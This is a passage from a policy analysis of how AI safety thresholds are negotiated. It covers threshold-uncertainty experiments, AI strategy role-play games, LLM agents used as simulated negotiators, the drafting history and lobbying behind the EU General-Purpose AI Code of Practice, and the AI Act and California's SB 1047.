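Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made the game more like a negotiation. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, both nonbinding, and then decided what to contribute. Players contributed by buying poker chips, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each player lost about €15.

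Half of the groups knew they needed 150 chips, while the other half knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel picked the number afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss.

| What players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
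|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger point and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Danger point only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the location of the danger point led players to propose larger contributions but give about half as much. Players' uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation.

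The prices explain why. Suppose the danger point is known to be 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. The last player's 15 chips cost €6 and prevent a €15 loss, so that player gains by buying them. If the point is known only to lie between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, while the chip costs its buyer €1. The group gains €2 from the chip, so everyone wants it bought, but whoever buys it loses money.

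In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that 80% of groups avoided disaster when the threshold was exactly 150, compared with 40% when it lay between 145 and 155. No group succeeded when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

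Hurlstone and his co-authors then ran a test with 240 people in groups of six, who played ten rounds and could see each other's contributions. Uncertainty did less harm in this setting. Groups had an average 90% chance of avoiding disaster when the danger point was known to be $120, and 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132, and their average chance was 61%. With ten groups in each condition, this improvement could be due to luck. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not help. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe. This was $2 more per player than an equal share of $120. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range.

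AI negotiators more closely resemble the groups that did not know the danger point. Nobody knows at what level of ability a model becomes catastrophic, and researchers disagree about the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that experiments have had mixed results on whether unknown odds make cooperation worse than known ones. If the climate results carry over, developers will endorse stricter goals than they act on, and slightly better tests of dangerous capabilities will not close the gap.

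However, a legal threshold can be exact even when the danger point is uncertain. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer that expects a heavy fine for ignoring the duties attached to it has a clear reason to comply, whatever it believes about the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend that climate treaties impose trade restrictions on countries that stay out. Their experiment did not test such penalties, because participants could not punish one another.

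It also made all players equally ignorant, whereas an AI developer may know more about the danger than the regulator does. If uncertainty weakens commitments, a developer that wants weak commitments has a reason to keep the regulator uncertain. None of these experiments shows how often people would do so.

### Unequal players and early moves

AI developers also differ greatly in what they can afford. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied inequality by fixing the first three rounds of Milinski's game for 240 students. In the unequal groups, a computer made three players pay €4 a round and let the other three pay nothing, so "poor" players entered the fourth round with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. In half of the groups, players could also announce what they intended to pay at two points in the game.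 The probability of loss was 50%.

Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. With samples this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap between five and two. The improvement among unequal groups, from two to six, is stronger evidence but still falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

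The announcements were not binding, yet players largely kept to them. Unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with an uncertain danger point, more than three-quarters of players paid less than they had pledged. Pledges seem to hold when everyone knows the target and can see who has paid. AI developers usually make safety pledges without a known target, and often without a way to see who has kept them. Some people may also not respond to talk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players persevere but had no effect on committed free riders.

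In the first round they controlled, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues did not assign players to be generous, so the groups with higher early payments may have been ones that would have cooperated anyway. The result is therefore only limited evidence that a leading developer can help by adopting strict safeguards before anyone requires them. The game also had no regulator, so it could not capture an effect in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, where a regulator works less hard for a law after a firm has acted early.

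The players' views of fairness depended on whether they were rich or poor. When asked if the rich should pay more in the later rounds, 90% of poor players agreed, compared with 62% of rich players. Large and small AI developers may well disagree in the same way about who should pay for testing. However, a rich player's only advantage in this game was having more money, while a leading AI company can also withhold information, lobby legislators or refuse access to its models.

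### Strategy games about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about AI. Players form four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game moves toward AI powerful enough to transform society as thoroughly as farming or the steam engine did.

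Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most of them with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Several patterns recurred:

- Companies stressed safety to governments and often neglected it in their own research.
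- Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when one did, at least one party usually broke it.
- No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the games are not evidence that companies outpace governments in reality. Early versions also included teams that could neither do AI research nor govern AI. Those teams had few moves and rarely affected the outcome. This fits the prediction that a group without a veto has influence only if it can change what happens when talks fail. But the games are a poor test of that prediction because they gave these teams few ways to do so, while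 real campaigners can sue, publish leaks and influence elections.

The same three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study with a fourth author who had led their discussion. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. All of the conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members take a strong interest in AI risk.

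How often something happened in the games is not an estimate of how likely it is in reality. Players who release a dangerous model lose nothing when the session ends, and they have no reputation to protect because there is no next turn. Real developers have sometimes been more cautious, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra, though neither model is nearly as advanced as the technology at the end of the game.

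Role-play is better at revealing moves that a negotiator has overlooked. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI until safety research is complete, then secretly continues. A treaty drafter can ask whether the proposed inspections would detect this without knowing how likely it is.

### Language models as negotiators

Researchers have also used language models as players, since they are cheaper than experts and can play thousands of games. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model play a regulator, a developer and a user. The developer chose whether to comply with safety rules, the regulator whether to enforce them and the user whether to adopt the product. When the user adopted the product and the regulator was strict, the developer earned 3.5 by complying and 2.5 by breaking the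 rules. When the regulator was lenient, the developer earned 4 by breaking them.

In one version, users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation. When the players were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, this made them more trusting and more compliant in single-round games. With Mistral Large, it had the opposite effect. A government using this simulation to decide whether to publish a regulator's record would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the model. The three players also took the rules as given, so the game concerns compliance rather than bargaining. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a "commentariat" that investigates developers' claims, which is about as close as these simulations come to including a civil society group.

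In *NomicLaw* (2025), AI models play five rounds in which each proposes a rule for an AI governance dilemma, defends it and votes, earning ten points if its proposal wins. The models have no interests beyond those points, and none would lose money under a strict rule, so the game cannot show whether the party with the most at stake gets the rule it wants.

AI agents may ignore the interests assigned to them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games based on Milinski's with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when paying could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice paid better at a given risk but then hardly changed what they did. When told that only their own payoff mattered,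 most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk.

This is a serious problem for testing the theory of legislative threats on such agents. An agent that pays the same whether disaster is impossible or nearly certain may also make the same concessions however likely a law is. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might deploy in large numbers, and stronger models may respond better to incentives. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) also warns that a model may repeat strategies it has learned from the experimental literature, which would make even a humanlike result hard to interpret.

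Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared simulations with documented cases, drawing on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. They asked models which groups a policy would affect and whether each would gain or lose. On 153 policies, a single model that considered all the groups together did better than separate agents that each played one group. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. The three models tested were already old, but the result goes against the main reason for simulating a negotiation, that interaction between the parties should reveal something a single analyst would miss.

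Le and colleagues also replayed 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a partner's proposal. Without the proposal, agents chose the action 5.8% of the time. They chose it 35.5% of the time when given the partner's full argument, and 40.5% of the time when the researchers only listed it as an option. A simulated developer that agrees to outside testing may therefore be responding to the mention of that option rather than to the argument for it.

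## The EU Code of Practice, draft by draft

The best-documented negotiation over AI safety thresholds is the one that produced the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its writers published three drafts before the final text, with notes explaining many of the changes, and campaigners obtained some of the companies' private lobbying papers. Unlike the players in the experiments, the companies had large sums at stake and would be subject to a binding law whether or not they signed the Code.

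The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but it is vague about what this involves, and the Code sets out how they can do so. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code states more cautiously that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements.

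### How the experts wrote it

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The nine experts in the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Euronews (2025) reported that some 1,000 participants could give feedback. The chairs decided what to do with it, and the Commission and the member states had to approve the result.

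The chairs published their first two drafts five weeks apart, on 14 November and 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They allowed two weeks for comments on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and just under four, over Christmas and New Year, for the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, with comments due by the end of the month. The AI Office received 427 submissions before the drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, which the Commission published ten weeks late, on 10 July. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August.

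### Who could speak to the drafters

Providers, the AI Act's term for companies that put models on the market, mostly wanted fewer and looser duties. Rights organisations such as Article 19 wanted the Code to cover discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights, while writers' groups concentrated on copyright. Policy institutes such as interface, a European think tank, pressed for outside testing of models before release. Civil society groups therefore had different priorities, and one could gain while another lost.

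*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives the fullest account of providers' access to the drafters. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and some of their sources were anonymous. They found that the chairs held dedicated workshops for providers. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Some 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders told the investigators that the promised minutes were never sent.

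Those organisations took part in working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council, who never received a full list of participants, wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. According to an Article 19 representative, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

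Google made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. They did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one. But the chairs did not decide by vote, so a company gained more from explaining an objection directly to the drafters than it lost by being in the minority. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records that some participants praised the openness of the process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. Both problems favour organisations with large policy teams.

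The investigators also questioned the neutrality of the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That would have given them some opportunity to influence the text, but the investigators do not identify a clause they changed. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

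Access narrowed further in the last months. In an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission was holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and had shown the latest version only to them. Nemitz is a retired Commission director and Oueslati a researcher at an AI governance organisation. If they are right, the other participants had no chance to object to the last round of changes before it was final.

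### What changed between versions

Zacherl (2025), one of the vice-chairs, reproduced the final text in *Code of Practice*, a website where readers can compare it with the drafts.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Five, after a merger of two | Four | Four |
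| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the required list | On the required list | Moved to an optional list | Not on the required list |
| Other risks | Provider may add them | Provider must consider a second list | Provider must add those it can reasonably foresee | Provider must search for them by a set process |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, with no details | Only under certain conditions | Harder to avoid | Required, with two exemptions |
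| Whistleblower protection | Reporting channels and protection | Adds deadlines and detailed duties | Cut back | Part of a duty to promote a healthy risk culture |
| Adequacy of the safety framework, and other reviews | Framework yearly, models every six months | Both at least every six months | Fixed six-month cycle for models dropped | Framework yearly or sooner, models when listed conditions arise |
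| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Provider | Provider, on a common scale where possible | Provider, with no common scale | Provider, in measurable tiers based on capabilities |

Several duties were strictest in the second draft, published in December 2024. Under the first draft, companies would have had to check once a year whether their safety framework was still adequate. The second draft required a check every six months. The final text returned to 12 months, with an earlier check if a company has reason to think the framework no longer works. Whether the regular checks appear to have been cut therefore depends on which draft one compares with the final text.

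Security followed a similar path. The first draft named no standard for protecting models from theft. The second set a standard, defined by the research organisation RAND, that should stop well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees but not governments. Under the final text, each company defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and then implements a list of protective measures or equivalents. The second draft may have been partly an opening bid, since the chairs noted beside the RAND standard that they expected feedback on it.

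The requirement for external evaluation took the opposite course and was weakest in the second draft, in December. The first draft called for sufficient independent testing before release but did not say who would do it or when it was necessary. The second required outside assessors only if a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the third draft "considerably diluted" compared with the first but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. interface (2025) described mandatory assessment as still "fiercely contested" at the time of the third draft.

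The external evaluation requirement remained, but with exemptions. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip external evaluation only if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The effect of the first exemption depends heavily on how companies interpret it. When the chairs introduced a similar idea in the third draft, they warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole". Their version covered only models derived from an already assessed one, with no more than a negligible gain on tests of general ability.

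Companies' duties after releasing a model grew stronger between the second draft and the final text. Under the second draft, companies would give researchers access to released models, and a suggested policy would let the researchers publish after 60 days. Under the final text, companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to any recorded reasoning from the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can learn more from a model with fewer safeguards because refusals hide less of what it can do. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

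The whistleblower clauses shrank, but companies covered by an existing EU directive kept its duties. The second draft had copied the main ones into the Code, including acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, and the chairs noted that the directive would apply in any case. They still considered the law inadequate. In a statement published with the final text, they asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers in AI, with anonymous communication and the same rights as under national schemes.

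The first draft already separated a required list of six risks from others, such as mass surveillance and major accidents, that companies "may" identify, although the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory dates this split to the second draft. The second draft was slightly stricter, because companies had to consider the other risks. Discrimination was removed from the required list in March, which left cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

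The final text has no optional list, but it keeps a weaker distinction between two classes of risk. Companies must always assess the four named risks. They must also consider broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any that are systemic. Discrimination could therefore be covered again, but a company must assess it only if its own analysis identifies it as a systemic risk.

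### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In all four versions, companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. The final text mainly constrains how they do so, in a sequence of steps:

1. For each of the four named risks, the company defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
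2. It describes the safeguards that each tier would require, and justifies why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again before going ahead.

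For risks outside the four, a company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit them.

One company could set its cyber limit at a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help, and another could set it at a model that can shut down a power grid. Both could be following the Code, even though the second company would release models that the first would hold back. The AI Office can question whether a tier is "appropriate" and whether the justification is good enough, but the Code contains no number to compare the tiers with. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate choice to set such limits, but under the Code companies write the limits and the regulator reviews them.

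The second draft came closer to a shared limit. It asked companies to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale", and to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable. The chairs removed the scale requirement in March because it contradicted the companies' freedom, under the same clause, to define tiers in different ways. The two provisions did conflict, but the chairs could also have resolved this by limiting that freedom.

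In CSET's view, the main safeguard is that companies set their tiers beforehand, so they cannot adjust their tolerance when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. The final text only partly supports this. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this class, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It may still update the framework later if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days. A company could therefore loosen its tiers to allow a release, but it would have to document the change.

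The public may never see that trail, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET regards this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. Most of the checking falls to the AI Office, and the chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

### How much was already company practice

The Code can also be judged against existing company practice. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages relevant to each measure in the third draft. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

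This shows that most of the draft had precedents in the industry, but not that any company already met it. Stelling and colleagues did not offer their comparison as a test of compliance. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still commit a company to much less. The passages for different measures can also come from different companies, so a draft with precedents for nearly every measure could still require more than any single company had promised.

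That helps to explain why the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international commitments, while CSET concluded that the final chapter went far beyond current practice. CSET was comparing the chapter with what assessments had found companies doing, and those assessments found acceptable risk thresholds "almost universally undefined". So even the Code's most permissive feature, which lets companies choose their own limits, added a duty for companies that had never stated any, though it changed less for the leading companies.

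### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The chairs' notes are the most direct evidence of the negotiation. In the second draft, the chairs reported that providers feared external assessment would become a system of official approval before release, and that providers considered such assessment premature because there were few qualified assessors. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. To address these concerns, the chairs limited the duty to obtain external assessment to specified cases and made clear that companies could disagree with their assessors and need not follow their recommendations.

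The chairs also changed the requirements for companies' reports to the AI Office in response to objections. The first draft required each report to be identical to the one the company used for its own decision. Respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into a model's dangers before staff could begin it, and the chairs dropped the requirement. They also moved the reporting deadline from before the release decision to the day of release, after providers objected that earlier reporting looked like a request for permission.

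In these cases the drafters named the objection that led to the change. But the notes don't show pressure that reached the chairs through the Commission or national governments, and drafters may prefer to present a concession as a clarification.

Discrimination is the best-known case. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, in which both companies argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The third draft then made it optional. The identical wording is strong evidence of coordination. The companies may have agreed on the text directly or taken it from a common source, such as a trade association.

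The evidence that the papers caused the change is weaker. They were addressed to governments, so their argument still had to reach the chairs. The chairs could also have reached the same conclusion from the AI Act alone. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can also discriminate, for example when an employer uses one to sort job applications. But the law was the same in November and December, when the chairs twice put discrimination on the required list. Lobbying probably contributed, either by supplying the argument or by making it harder to ignore. The minutes of the provider workshops might show which.

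Some respondents wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary and did not get it, but this does not necessarily mean that the companies were weak. A member of an AI governance organisation told the investigators that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright, where the third draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts". Companies may have accepted outside testing because they cared more about their training data. If so, anyone who studied only the safety chapter would underestimate their influence, and the groups that wanted testing gained partly because writers were losing ground on copyright.

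Some changes helped companies even though the chairs gave a different reason for them. The second draft set numerical targets, such as requiring that 80% of the tests used for the highest risk tier be state of the art. The chairs removed all of these targets in March, in many cases because companies could meet them without improving safety. For instance, a company could raise its percentage by leaving out older tests that were still informative. The reason is sound, but the AI Office also lost a simple way to show that a company had fallen short. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society participant, objected that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

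### Signatures as bargaining power

The companies knew that a voluntary code without signatories would embarrass the Commission. In early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if providers stayed out, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati made the same criticism from outside the talks. They argued that some in the EU had given large companies a means to weaken the text by treating their signatures as the measure of success.

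Civil society groups could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and the drafting continued. Others feared that their presence would lend legitimacy to a weak text, but stayed because they expected a weaker one if they left. This fits the bargaining models' prediction about groups without a veto.

The Commission could also give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures, or write its own rules, and Nemitz and Oueslati urged it not to underuse this leverage. The earlier bargaining formula shows why such a power may not be enough. A regulator that badly wants signatures will accept a weaker rule to get them, even when it has the legal power to impose a stricter one. Suppose a rule of stringency 8 is certain to follow if the talks fail. If failure would harm both sides equally, they agree on 8. If the harm would be 5 for the regulator and only 1 for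 the developer, they agree on 6.

The US government made it riskier for the Commission to let the Code fail. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies, and Vice President Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. The Commission was also softening its approach to regulation on its own. It had dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI, and the commissioner responsible for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Companies had reason to doubt that the Commission would replace the Code with stricter rules.

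CSET reported that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had voiced support for the code and Meta had refused to sign. Google and Microsoft had attacked the second draft in their papers, but both signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This fits the view that copyright was the harder issue for companies, although one company is thin evidence.

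Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence of how strict the final text is. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the company announced in February that it would not sign, months before that text existed, and did not change its mind after the March concessions. They suggest that some companies also threatened not to sign as a way of siding with the US government. Meta must still comply with the law, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much the AI Office will ask of companies that choose their own methods.

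### Disputes after publication

A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code lets companies do less than the AI Act requires. The Act obliges them to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, but the Code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records her request for an explanation, and The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later listed the inquiry as still open. The disputed clause does not concern safety thresholds. But if the complaint is justified, the negotiations weakened a duty already set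 in law, which is more serious than softening a draft.

The chairs wanted the safety chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Under the preamble to their third draft, an update would apply only to companies that signed it, so a company could refuse any revision.

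## What changed in the bills: the EU AI Act and US state laws

In December 2023, EU legislators settled the duties that the Code of Practice interprets, after three governments had tried to remove them. US state legislators began a similar argument two months later. The state bills are useful evidence because their original texts, many of the demands and the results are public. In California, Senator Scott Wiener wrote both the strictest early bill and the much lighter law that followed it.

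### How the EU arrived at 10²⁵

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to sort job applications would have had duties, while the developer of the model inside it would only have had to cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the negotiations that followed among member states in the Council. The Slovenian presidency excluded general-purpose AI in 2021, and the French presidency included it in 2022. The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, extended some duties to general-purpose AI but postponed the details, and a provider could avoid those duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms.

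Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Its June 2023 position covered all general-purpose models, then called "foundation models", regardless of size. It would have required developers to reduce the risks they could foresee to people's health, safety and basic rights, as well as to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove.

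Talks on a compromise broke down on 9 November 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that France, Germany and Italy in particular opposed any rules for foundation models at a technical meeting. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the rules. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), France wanted "regulated self-regulation", and Germany and Italy backed it in a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the three countries also wanted no sanctions at first.

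The three governments mainly argued that binding rules would put French and German developers at a disadvantage. In a statement on the talks, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) replied that exempting the models would shift the burden to the firms that build on them, which would have to fix the same fault a thousand times instead of once at the source. He put compliance at about 1% of development costs for models trained with around 10²⁴ operations. That figure came from The Future Society, which was campaigning for the rules, but the true cost would have to be much higher to support the governments' case. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule that binds only downstream firms can also lead developers to do less on safety.

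The deal of 8 December set binding requirements for all general-purpose models and additional ones for the most capable. Codes of practice would supplement these requirements, not replace them, so the three governments did not get their central demand.

The compute threshold entered the talks late. Negotiators considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP and chose 10²⁵. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* does not attribute the figures to particular parties, so their preferences can only be inferred from their broader positions. A low figure would have come closest to Parliament's text, which covered all models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a threshold below that would have covered many companies. The highest figure, 10²⁶, had appeared as an example in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which staff of OpenAI and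 Google DeepMind helped write. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes that President Biden's order also used that figure.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, but no model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha was known to have released. It was stricter than the American threshold but still spared the companies that France and Germany were defending. This is consistent with the two governments having influenced the number, but a legislator who only wanted to single out the few most capable models might have chosen the same one.

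The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class based on other criteria, such as its test performance or number of users. The December text treated 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact.

France and Germany kept pressing for looser rules until the member states approved the deal on 2 February 2024. France gave in after obtaining regular updates to the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, and its economy ministry said the country had "been heard". Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had been told that the concessions would protect a European rival to American companies.

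By April 2026 those updates had not changed the number, although France and Germany had kept asking for a higher one. Legislators have been more willing to relax other parts of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that legislators delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The final EU AI Act is more favorable to developers than Parliament's text of June 2023, because it dropped the risk duties for most models. It is still far stricter than the Commission's original proposal, and most of that tightening came after ChatGPT's release, when legislators could see what they were regulating.

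### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, also set its threshold by compute, at 10²⁶ operations. The bill required the developer of a model above that threshold to be able to shut the model down completely and to certify to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, that it had taken precautions. A false certification could amount to perjury. The attorney general could sue over poor precautions before anyone had been hurt. Wiener later limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which reassured some start-ups.

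In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It mainly asked the state to punish developers mostly for actual catastrophes rather than for how they tried to prevent them. If a catastrophe occurred, courts would consider the quality of the company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to drop a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing power.

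The legislature made most of these changes in August. It dropped the division and gave some of its work to a smaller board. It limited the main penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation earlier. The quality of a developer's safety plan became evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature kept the checks on cloud customers, and Wiener acknowledged that he had not accepted everything Anthropic wanted. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government.

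This is one of the clearest cases of a developer's written requests appearing in a bill on safety thresholds. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 despite Anthropic's support. For the companies that opposed any such law, the veto was better than even a heavily amended bill, so they had no reason to compromise with Wiener.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds, but it does not explain why the law he signed a year later had the same threshold of 10²⁶ and reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The law differed from the earlier bill in how much it required of the companies it covered.

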